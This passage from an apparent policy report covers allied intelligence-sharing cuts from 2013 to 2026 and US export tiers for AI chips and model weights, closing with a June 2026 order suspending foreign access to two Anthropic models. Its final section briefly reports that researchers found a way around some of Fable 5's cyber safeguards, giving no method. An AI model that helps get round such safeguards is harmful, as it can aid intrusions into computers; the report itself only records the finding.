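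Russia still decided where the Americans could go. In 2003 congressional auditors reported that the US Department of Energy could not get into many buildings in the Russian weapons complex, which delayed its work there. Warhead assembly plants stayed closed to them. American officials sometimes had to accept photographs or Russian assurances that the equipment was in place, so they had the least evidence of how their money was spent at the most sensitive sites.

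The main agreement behind the aid expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement replaced it, but in December 2014, with relations in crisis over Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would end most of the joint work on its territory. Most of the planned upgrades were finished by then, but the United States lost much of its ability to see whether Russia was maintaining them.

Similar work with China was smaller and more fragile. Siegfried Hecker, who had directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and led much of the early cooperation with Russia, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American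 warhead designs. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit group. Experts from the two countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

### Peer reviews by the IAEA

A state can also have foreigners examine its nuclear security without giving the results to any other government. The IAEA has run such reviews, called IPPAS missions, since 1996. By the 100th mission, in Zambia, teams had visited 60 countries, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*.

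The host state has a lot of control over a mission, which takes place only if the state asks for one. The state chooses from five modules, which cover national rules, a particular facility, transport, radioactive sources and computer security. The team compares what it finds with international agreements, IAEA guidance and good practice elsewhere. It then writes a report that the IAEA treats as "Highly Confidential" and shares only with the host (IAEA, 2016). The state can ask for follow-up help, such as training.

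Countries with nuclear weapons take part too. Britain was the first of them to host a mission, in 2011, and asked for a follow-up in 2016, according to *IAEA International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions*, a page from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. In the United States, a nine-person team spent 11 days reviewing security and visited a reactor facility at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Experts come from many countries, and a mission to Zimbabwe had a leader from Côte d'Ivoire and members from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia.

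Confidentiality makes the reviews acceptable to the host but limits their value to everyone else. A rival learns that a mission took place, and perhaps what the host chooses to publish, but not whether the team found security weaknesses. A state that invites reviewers back probably takes security seriously, but a voluntary review of selected sites can't rule out problems at the others.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could in principle escape their trade-off by telling a rival only whether a state has passed. IPPAS missions advise the host and give other governments no verdict. Both sides would need to trust a monitor that reported a verdict to a rival, and after the CIA's penetration of the inspections in Iraq, a host might reasonably wonder whether the inspectors' notes would stay confidential.

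### What NATO exchanged with Russia

NATO's relations with Russia were closer to a partnership than to arms control. Russia joined Partnership for Peace in 1994, and its troops served alongside NATO's in Bosnia and Kosovo until 2003. A March 1997 draft of the *NATO-Russia Charter* stated that Russia no longer regarded the alliance as an adversary. According to *The NATO-Russia Council* (Lunn, 2013), the joint council set up in 1997 worked reasonably well and was useful for exchanging information. A new council replaced it in 2002.

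Most of the known exchanges between NATO and Russia were about threats they shared. In December 2004 they signed letters on Russian support for a naval operation against terrorism in the Mediterranean, NATO (2004) announced. Several Russian ships later took part. NATO (2010) described regular exchanges of information on terrorism. *Support for ISAF and the Afghan Armed Forces* describes another project, in which air traffic centres in Russia and NATO countries shared data so that they could warn each other of suspicious flights. That system became operational in December 2011.

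NATO's rules also allowed for classified exchange with Russia. NATO's 2012 directive includes the sample marking NATO/RUSSIA CONFIDENTIAL, in a category for information created within a joint activity that the alliance's members have approved. The marking would therefore have gone on papers written for work with Russia, while existing NATO papers released to Moscow keep their original NATO marking. Confidential is also usually the highest level open to non-members that join a NATO-led force with only a security assurance.

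The sample shows that NATO was prepared to handle secrets jointly with Russia at a modest level, but not how many such papers existed or what they contained. The directive gave Russia no right to the alliance's own plans. Data on a hijacked airliner would have been of little use to Russia against NATO, unlike a plan for defending Estonia.

The European Union and Russia signed an agreement on protecting classified information in June 2010. EU governments had authorised talks in November 2003, and the two sides had a text by the summer of 2008, when the war between Russia and Georgia delayed the signing. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, was to coordinate the agreement on the Russian side, according to B2's *The "secret defense" information exchange agreement with Russia finalized* (2009). Like other security agreements, it did not oblige either side to share anything.

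In April 2014, after Russia's intervention in Ukraine, NATO suspended all practical cooperation with Russia, including the exchange of flight data. It kept channels open only for talks between ambassadors and more senior officials, according to *NATO-Russia Council*.

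## What happened to sharing when trust fell, 2013 to 2026

NATO announced its break with Russia in 2014, but allies rarely announce that they have stopped sharing something with each other. An official marks a subject NOFORN or leaves a partner out of a meeting, and the agreements don't change. Outsiders usually hear of these cuts from unnamed officials, and the government responsible often denies them, so the evidence is much better for some cases than for others.

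### Germany asks for a no-spying agreement

In October 2013 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called President Obama about signs that NSA had been monitoring her mobile phone. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not in future, but it didn't say whether it had done so in the past. After the Snowden leaks, Berlin wanted a written agreement giving it the exemption from spying that NSA claimed to give its second parties. Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, had said in August that the Americans had offered one.

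Germany never got a no-spy agreement. In January 2014 Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, but a later president could drop this policy, and it didn't cover other German officials or ordinary citizens. The next month he said "there's no country where we have a no-spy agreement", and added that this included Britain. The published UKUSA text supports him, since it contains no promise not to spy. German journalists later published emails in which White House officials had avoided committing themselves, so Pofalla had probably overstated the American commitment.

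Germany made the clearest cut in sharing. In 2015 it emerged that NSA's search terms at Bad Aibling, a listening station in Bavaria, had included European governments and companies. Germany's foreign intelligence service then demanded a reason for every term. NSA didn't give reasons for its internet searches, and in May the service stopped running them. Telephone searches continued because NSA already gave reasons for those. German media reported in January 2016 that the internet searches had resumed after about eight months.

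### A leak from the inner ring

In April 2023, photographs of Top Secret American briefing papers spread across the internet from Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had posted them for his friends. Many of the papers were about the war in Ukraine, and one listed the number of British and other NATO special forces there. Others showed that the United States had been spying on allies, including South Korea. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 and received a 15-year sentence that November.

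He held a Top Secret clearance but had no need to know most of what he read. Air Force investigators found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and had failed to report it properly. The United States requires its partners to protect secrets about as well as it does, but in this case it did not protect its own very well.

No Five Eyes government announced that it would share less as a result. Canada had also kept its place in the partnership after the 2012 arrest of Jeffrey Delisle, a naval officer who had sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia for more than four years. The members seem to tolerate occasional leaks because they value the exchange highly. Britain and New Zealand also probably could not have punished Washington in 2023 without losing more than the Americans did.

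### A week without American intelligence

In March 2025, the United States cut intelligence sharing much more broadly, this time with Ukraine. On 28 February, President Trump and Vice President Vance berated President Zelensky on camera in the Oval Office. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that Washington had paused weapons shipments and intelligence sharing, according to Kyiv Post's *Trump Could Share Sensitive Intel with Russia, Former US Officials Warn*. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

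An American official confirmed this cut on the record, so nobody seriously disputes it, but its extent is less certain. Kyiv Post repeats a Daily Mail report that Washington also barred British agencies, including GCHQ, from passing American intelligence to Ukraine. The claim is secondhand, but originator control would allow such a ban, and the NSA reportedly asked its partners to do something similar when it cut off New Zealand in 1985.

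### The NOFORN order of July 2025

On 21 August 2025 CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had stopped the sharing of intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with the other Five Eyes countries. Her directive, dated 20 July, classified all such intelligence as NOFORN, so partners could receive only what was already public. It did not cover operational military intelligence, such as the data that helps Ukraine defend itself, according to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) added that the directive also limited sharing between American agencies.

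Officials normally decide on release one report at a time, but the order applied in advance to every report on the talks. If the order covered intercepted messages, it would also have been hard to reconcile with the 1955 UKUSA text, under which the United States needs British agreement to withhold a product. It is not known whether Washington asked for that agreement.

All the published accounts rely on unnamed officials who spoke to CBS, so they don't independently confirm one another. None gives an end date. Former officials disagreed about the effect, according to Mail.ru's *Что значит отказ США от обмена разведданными по Украине с союзниками* (in Russian). Steven Cash, formerly of the CIA, thought Western governments would find it harder to hold a common position without a shared understanding of the situation. Ezra Cohen, a former Pentagon official, expected little harm because the allies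 had often held different positions.

### What the Dutch and British held back

Dutch intelligence began withholding information from the United States in 2025. In April the services had not scaled down cooperation, according to an investigation summarised in DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October the heads of the civilian and military services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, were telling the newspaper de Volkskrant that they shared less with Washington and worked more closely with other Europeans. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) links their caution to what they saw as Trump's increasingly autocratic course.

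Serving heads of intelligence almost never say publicly that they withhold information from the United States, which makes this the best-attested case of an ally doing so. The two chiefs did not list what they had withheld. In a letter asking Gabbard whether the reports were accurate, two Democrats on the House intelligence committee quoted Reesink as saying "sometimes we don't share things anymore" (Himes and Castro, 2025). Both chiefs also called overall relations with the Americans excellent, according to Odessa Journal's *Dutch intelligence is reducing its data sharing with U.S. intelligence agencies*.

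The British cut was narrower. Britain has territories in the Caribbean and had long helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. In September 2025 American forces began to destroy such boats instead of stopping them, and by 21 November they had killed 83 people in 21 strikes, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN, in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, that Britain stopped sharing intelligence on the boats around the start of October because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

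Her sources were anonymous. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, but Downing Street did not deny it, as Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted. The story is probably right, because the British government was better placed than Rubio to know what Britain was sending.

Other governments with the same worry responded differently. Canada kept working with the U.S. Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security forces to suspend all dealings with American agencies while the strikes continued. Within days his interior minister said cooperation against drug trafficking would go on.

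### South Korea and the plant at Kusong

On 6 March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea was enriching uranium at Kusong. Washington believed he had revealed American intelligence, while his ministry said he had relied on open sources. The United States then stopped sharing some information about North Korea's nuclear programme.

At first the evidence was thin. In April an unnamed South Korean official said that the two countries were still sharing intelligence on missile launches "as usual" (The Korea Times, 2026). The national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, would neither confirm nor deny a cut (Stars and Stripes, 2026). By October South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) had acknowledged that Washington had been restricting some data on nuclear facilities for more than seven months. It said the US was still sharing other intelligence,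 including on missiles, conventional forces, North Korean politics and cybersecurity (UA.News, *Seoul says intelligence sharing with US remains active despite restrictions*).

The Americans had also asked that the NIS not attend a June meeting of American, Japanese and South Korean officials on North Korean cyber threats. The service attributed this to a misunderstanding that the two sides had since resolved. But in October a senior American official said that Washington expected Seoul to uphold the alliance's standards, particularly on intelligence and counterintelligence, according to The Korea Times' *US expects S. Korea to 'uphold' alliance standards amid intelligence cooperation concerns* (2026).

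On 23 November President Lee Jae Myung replaced Chung and the head of the NIS. In early December, when the restriction had lasted most of the year, a senior South Korean diplomat said that sharing was not yet back to normal but that he expected it to be soon. He added that it had begun to improve before the reshuffle, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*.

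### Ukraine's missing warnings

In October 2026 American negotiators reportedly warned Ukraine that it might lose intelligence if it kept striking Russian oil refineries. An American representative denied making a direct threat, but Zelensky's senior aide Pavlo Palisa confirmed receiving such calls, according to UA.News' *The Great Political Game*. On the evening of 12 October five ballistic missiles struck Kyiv before the sirens sounded, and two people died. Zelensky said that Ukraine had received no warning from its partners. Trump told reporters that the United States had not stopped sharing intelligence, according to PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026).

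The Ukrainian air force initially blamed a technical fault at its partners' end, and the foreign minister said that the exchange was continuing. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, also denied that it had stopped, but his denial adds little evidence because he was relying on Trump's own statement, according to tv3.lt's *JAV pareigūnas prabilo apie žvalgybos duomenų perdavimą Ukrainai*.

Ukrainian officials suspected that Washington was turning missile warnings off and on. *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* (Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska) reported that officials believed the first missiles in one Sunday attack came without warning and that the warnings returned for a second wave. They had received no explanation and could not say whether weather or equipment was to blame. In an interview published on 18 October, Zelensky said that sharing had been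 interrupted and then "de-blocked", according to *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelensky says* (2026). An interruption seems likely, but it is much less clear that anyone ordered it.

In the same week, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of its Starlink satellite service, and units reported that drones and vehicles lost their connection above roughly 100 miles an hour, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026). Trump said he had not ordered this restriction either. A drone crew that knows where a target is still can't attack it without a connection, so the two losses made each other worse.

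### What the cuts have in common

| Cut | Scope | Length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to US, 2015 | Internet searches at one station | About eight months | German media reports |
| US to Ukraine, March 2025 | General | About a week | CIA director, on the record |
| US to Five Eyes, July 2025 | Russia–Ukraine peace talks | No known end | Unnamed officials, through CBS |
| Netherlands to US, 2025 | Case by case | No known end | Both service chiefs, on the record |
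| Britain to US, 2025 | Suspected drug boats | No known end | Unnamed sources, not denied in London |
| US to South Korea, 2026 | Some nuclear intelligence | Until at least early December | Acknowledged by Seoul |
| US to Ukraine, October 2026 | Missile warnings | Days, on and off | Claimed by Kyiv, denied by Washington |

None of these cuts ended a security agreement. South Korea nearly ended one in a separate dispute in 2019. It announced that it would leave its military information agreement with Japan, then suspended the decision hours before the agreement would have lapsed.

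Most of the cuts were limited to particular topics, but the pause of March 2025 applied to a country, Ukraine. A second cut directed at a country may be under way. In November 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a classified memo restricting military cooperation with Canada, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The US restricts military cooperation with Canada*. His spokesman didn't deny it. The memo covers defence ties in general, and its effect on intelligence sharing is unknown.

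Distrust of a partner's security and distrust of its policy call for different remedies. In the disclosure rule B > pL + H, a careless minister raises p, the chance of a leak. South Korea could lower p again by controlling more tightly who sees American reports. Britain's objection over the Caribbean concerned H, the harm from the recipient's own use. Even if the Coast Guard had leaked nothing, American forces could still have used British reports to sink a boat. The United States could remove that worry only by changing its policy, or by making and keeping a promise about use of the kind Canada wanted.

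The United States withheld intelligence from Ukraine in March 2025 to change what Kyiv did, and resumed sharing when Kyiv agreed to a ceasefire, so this case fits neither description. Fear of leaks gives a state more reason to withhold whatever would do the most damage if it got out, but a state that wants leverage will naturally withhold what its partner needs most.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Experts interviewed in *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (Park, 2026) attributed the rift to Washington's mistrust of particular South Korean officials and wider changes in the alliance. Chung and the NIS chief both favoured more independence from Washington. Power also matters. No ally is known to have cut off the United States after a junior American airman leaked a large number of secret documents, but Seoul lost months of nuclear intelligence because of one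 sentence from a South Korean minister.

### The case that little changed

Some officials think the disputes matter less than the intelligence sharing that continued through them. In March 2026 Trump attacked the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, for initially refusing to let American aircraft use British bases against Iran. Starmer replied that the two countries were sharing intelligence "on a 24/7 basis in the usual way" (Cyprus Mail, 2026). South Korea's NIS said the overall volume of American intelligence had not declined, according to The Korea Times' *US reaffirms alliance cooperation after Lee names new foreign, unification ministers* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust*, though critical of Washington, described the signs of withdrawal as "not yet a sea change".

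The claim holds up well for most of these cases. Germany kept running telephone searches for the NSA, and Britain's cut covered only one kind of boat in one sea. The claim fails for Ukraine in March 2025. The volume of sharing is also a poor measure, because Seoul could receive as many reports as before and still lack the ones it most wanted, on enrichment plants.

Signs of a wider change are weaker but come from several places. In January 2026 NATO sources told The i Paper that Europeans were withholding intelligence over Trump's threats to take Greenland, according to Charter 97's *European Countries Have Begun To Curtail Intelligence Sharing With The U.S* (2026). The sources were anonymous and the report gave few details. In December 2025 Denmark's defence intelligence service had publicly named the United States as a potential security risk, according to GZERO Media's *An ally under suspicion*.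 UNN reported that an official from a Five Eyes country told the Washington Post that the amount of data the United States sent through separate channels had fallen over the past year.

Officials who insist that nothing has changed may not know whether it has. Ukraine noticed the missing warnings because missiles arrived without them, but no similar event reveals a missing report on peace talks.

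## Country tiers for AI chips and model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

The United States also sorts countries into tiers for the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. These tiers are public, unlike most release lists for intelligence, because exporters have to know which sales need a licence. The most ambitious version was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

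BIS gave its reasons in the preamble, whose opening appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It said advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also expected large economic and social benefits from models held by approved organisations under secure conditions.

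### Three groups of countries

The regulatory text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It divides the world outside the United States into three groups:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No cap, and no licence for local companies that sign a certification | No licence if the company stores them securely |
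| Middle | All other countries | Licence, with a cap for each country | Presumption of denial |
| Barred | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country, including both Iceland and India, had the same cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The cap was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

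BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent for a government that gave Washington assurances on matters such as its own export controls. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts at roughly 1,700 chips. These small orders would not have counted towards the cap, which applied only to licensed chips.

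Large data-centre companies could apply for approval as "validated end users". A company from a favoured country could then put up to 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's basic cap. A company from a middle country could get approval for one country at a time, up to about 320,000 chips by 2027, if the host government had an arrangement with Washington.

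The tiers applied to companies as well as places. A German company in Munich could buy chips without a licence under an exception that the Munich branch of a Polish company could not use.

### The allies left in the middle group

Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were outside the favoured group: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. Fourteen of these countries also belong to the European Union. With Austria, Cyprus and Malta, this put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group. Ireland was in the favoured group although it has never joined NATO.

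The United States and the 18 countries it favoured were the 14 members of SIGINT Seniors Europe plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The overlap may be a coincidence. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China, particularly on export controls, and countries that cooperate closely on one sensitive subject often do so on others.

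The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. In a joint statement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on selected member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also restricted trade within the EU's single market, since a company that bought chips in Munich under the exception had to promise not to pass them to anyone in Kraków without US permission.

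### The control on model weights

BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The threshold would rise as published models improved, because BIS exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one.

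Sending such weights to any foreign country required a licence, but companies from the favoured countries could keep them without one anywhere outside the barred group if the facility met certain security conditions. A Canadian company could therefore have kept a copy in a secure data centre in Warsaw, but BIS would probably have refused a Polish company a licence to keep one in Toronto. The control also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on chips under American export control.

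BIS restricted copies of the weights but not use of the model. A validated end user could offer customers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model and receive its answers. A Polish bank could therefore have used a model even though no Polish company was likely to receive its weights. The licence requirement also did not stop permanent employees of a developer in the United States or a favoured country from seeing the weights, whatever their nationality. A separate order covered foreign nationals in June 2026.

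### Security conditions for data centres

Validated end users and anyone who stored weights abroad under the exception had to meet detailed security conditions. Their data centres had to follow FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified American government data. The server area could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a barred country.

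Weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. Companies also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through it in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the rate at which the stricter condition begins is

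2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

That is about one megabit a second, far slower than an ordinary home broadband connection.

An independent assessor had to certify every year that a validated end user's data centres met the basic standard, and the company had to make the certificate available to BIS. BIS could also audit the company's records and facilities. The rule did not require anyone to show this evidence to the host government, so Poland, for example, might have had a frontier model's weights on its territory without receiving any evidence from Washington that they were safe.

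Alliance ties were still a factor when BIS judged whether a barred country might control or influence a company. BIS was to consider any relevant security and information-exchange agreements along with other factors, including the company's finances and its record of unauthorised technology transfers.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Compliance with most of the rule was due to start on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The weights control therefore never applied in practice, and neither did the security conditions, which had a deadline of January 2026.

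Older controls stayed in force, so exporters still needed licences to send advanced chips to China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

The Diffusion Rule was not repealed. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to rule on the legal status of the press release that had suspended it. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

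From 10 July 2026, a special arrangement by BIS allowed government agencies and approved companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to receive advanced chips without a licence. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, BIS justified this by citing military cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's improved export controls. Two of the approved companies, both Emirati AI companies, must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply for their status.

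### What replaced the rule

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The new rule removed the 4E091 control, the country tiers and the scheme for approving data-centre companies, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Neither that summary nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions any new control on weights.

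The main new control covers rented computing power. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will give companies from barred countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

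BIS adds up capacity across linked sites. If a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and a linked one in Sweden rents the same company another 400, the total is about 14.2 million TPP (900 × 15,800), so the suppliers need a licence. They also need one if a company from a third country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Exporters must ask how the data centre checks its customers, and they cannot ignore a refusal to answer. An operator that later switches to a prohibited use needs permission even if somebody else imported the chips.

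WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed as a small order. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the old one applied to purchases by ordinary buyers outside the barred group and the new one applies to rentals by companies from inside it. Companies that exceed the new threshold may still get permission, since BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

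A second control depends on where the chips are going. Sales to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Sales to the UAE also need a licence unless every recipient is on BIS's approved list, but BIS presumes approval of licence applications. Sales to about 45 countries now need licences for all or most buyers, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

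The third control applies to chip manufacturing. Many companies design chips but pay others to make and package them. The manufacturer now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight report that only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in two of BIS's country groups, A:1 and A:5, can qualify as authorized. A:1 contains most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, and A:5 contains countries that qualify for broader licence exceptions. Israel is in neither group, so the manufacturer needs a licence if the designer is Israeli and BIS has not already approved it.

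### Diversion risk and alliance

Governments choose who receives intelligence largely by alliance and by how well the recipient protects secrets. BIS chose the five new countries because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with Chinese or other barred companies. This risk corresponds to p, the chance of a leak, in the disclosure rule B > pL + H. H, the harm from the recipient's own use, seems to have mattered little, since BIS did not present Singapore's use of AI as a threat. Thailand has been an American treaty ally since 1954, but exports to it now need licences that exports to neutral Austria do not.

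The two systems also differ because chips are physical objects. A cap suits chips because a few hundred stray ones do limited harm, whereas a single stray copy of a secret can do all the damage. Model weights are more like secrets in this respect, and the 4E091 control resembled a security agreement more than the chip caps did, since it depended on who held the weights and how well they protected them.

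The chip tiers of 2025 ranked countries by how many chips BIS would let each buy, but the rules of November 2026 do not produce a single ranking. Israeli buyers apparently need no licence for ordinary purchases, but Israeli designers cannot newly qualify as authorized. Emirati designers apparently can qualify, because the UAE has been in group A:5 since July, although most buyers there still need a licence. The UAE's treatment shows that alliance and commercial interests still influence export controls.

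### Arguments for and against country tiers

A ban that covers only China is easy to evade, because a smuggler can buy chips in a third country and ship them to China. Country tiers add checks on those routes, and caps limit how many chips can be diverted if the checks fail. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the Diffusion Rule as a barrier against diversion that also covered cloud access and the theft of model weights. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that the rule would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing the benefits with partner countries, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

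Tiers also give governments a reason to tighten their own controls, since Washington can offer more chips in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another American think tank, observed that the Diffusion Rule would turn chip exports into diplomatic leverage. The Trump administration rejected the rule as too complex, but eighteen months later it confirmed part of the argument for tiers in practice by naming five more countries whose buyers need licences.

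Critics object that sorting buyers by country is too crude. Most buyers in Malaysia or Portugal have no plans to supply China but face the same restrictions as those who do. Harithas warned of "collateral damage" to allies and partners, and The Diplomat predicted a two-tiered world order that might produce the opposite of what Washington intended. The chip industry had a commercial interest in unrestricted sales, but its objections went beyond revenue. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the controls threatened to discourage the use of American technology. If fewer countries used it, Washington would also have less leverage.

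Neither side can point to results from the Diffusion Rule, because BIS never enforced it. The criticism of crude tiers is most convincing for the European allies in the middle group. The regulatory text does not explain why chips would be more likely to reach China from Portugal than from Ireland. The criticism is weaker for the five countries of November 2026, which BIS chose because of a specific risk, though outsiders cannot easily judge the strength of its evidence.

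A government can rely less on a buyer's nationality if it can check where the chips are. The Diffusion Rule asked some companies to show that they could check this, for example by measuring how quickly a chip replied to a secure server nearby. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Warsaw within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away (200 × 10 ÷ 2), which rules out Shanghai. The test can't reveal whether a company in Shanghai is renting the chip, so the November rule still depends largely on what data centres report about their customers.

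## Which allies could use or test the most capable models in 2026

The Diffusion Rule would have restricted copies of a model's weights but left most foreigners free to use the model over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models and made no exception for the other Five Eyes countries.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and automatic filters blocked requests that might help someone break into computers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

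At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

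Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Although the order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, neither group of customers could use the models for two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. A company that had them could respond to a later order by cutting off only foreigners.

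The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the White House each had an obvious interest in their own version of events. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that less capable models could do everything shown in the Amazon researchers' report. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

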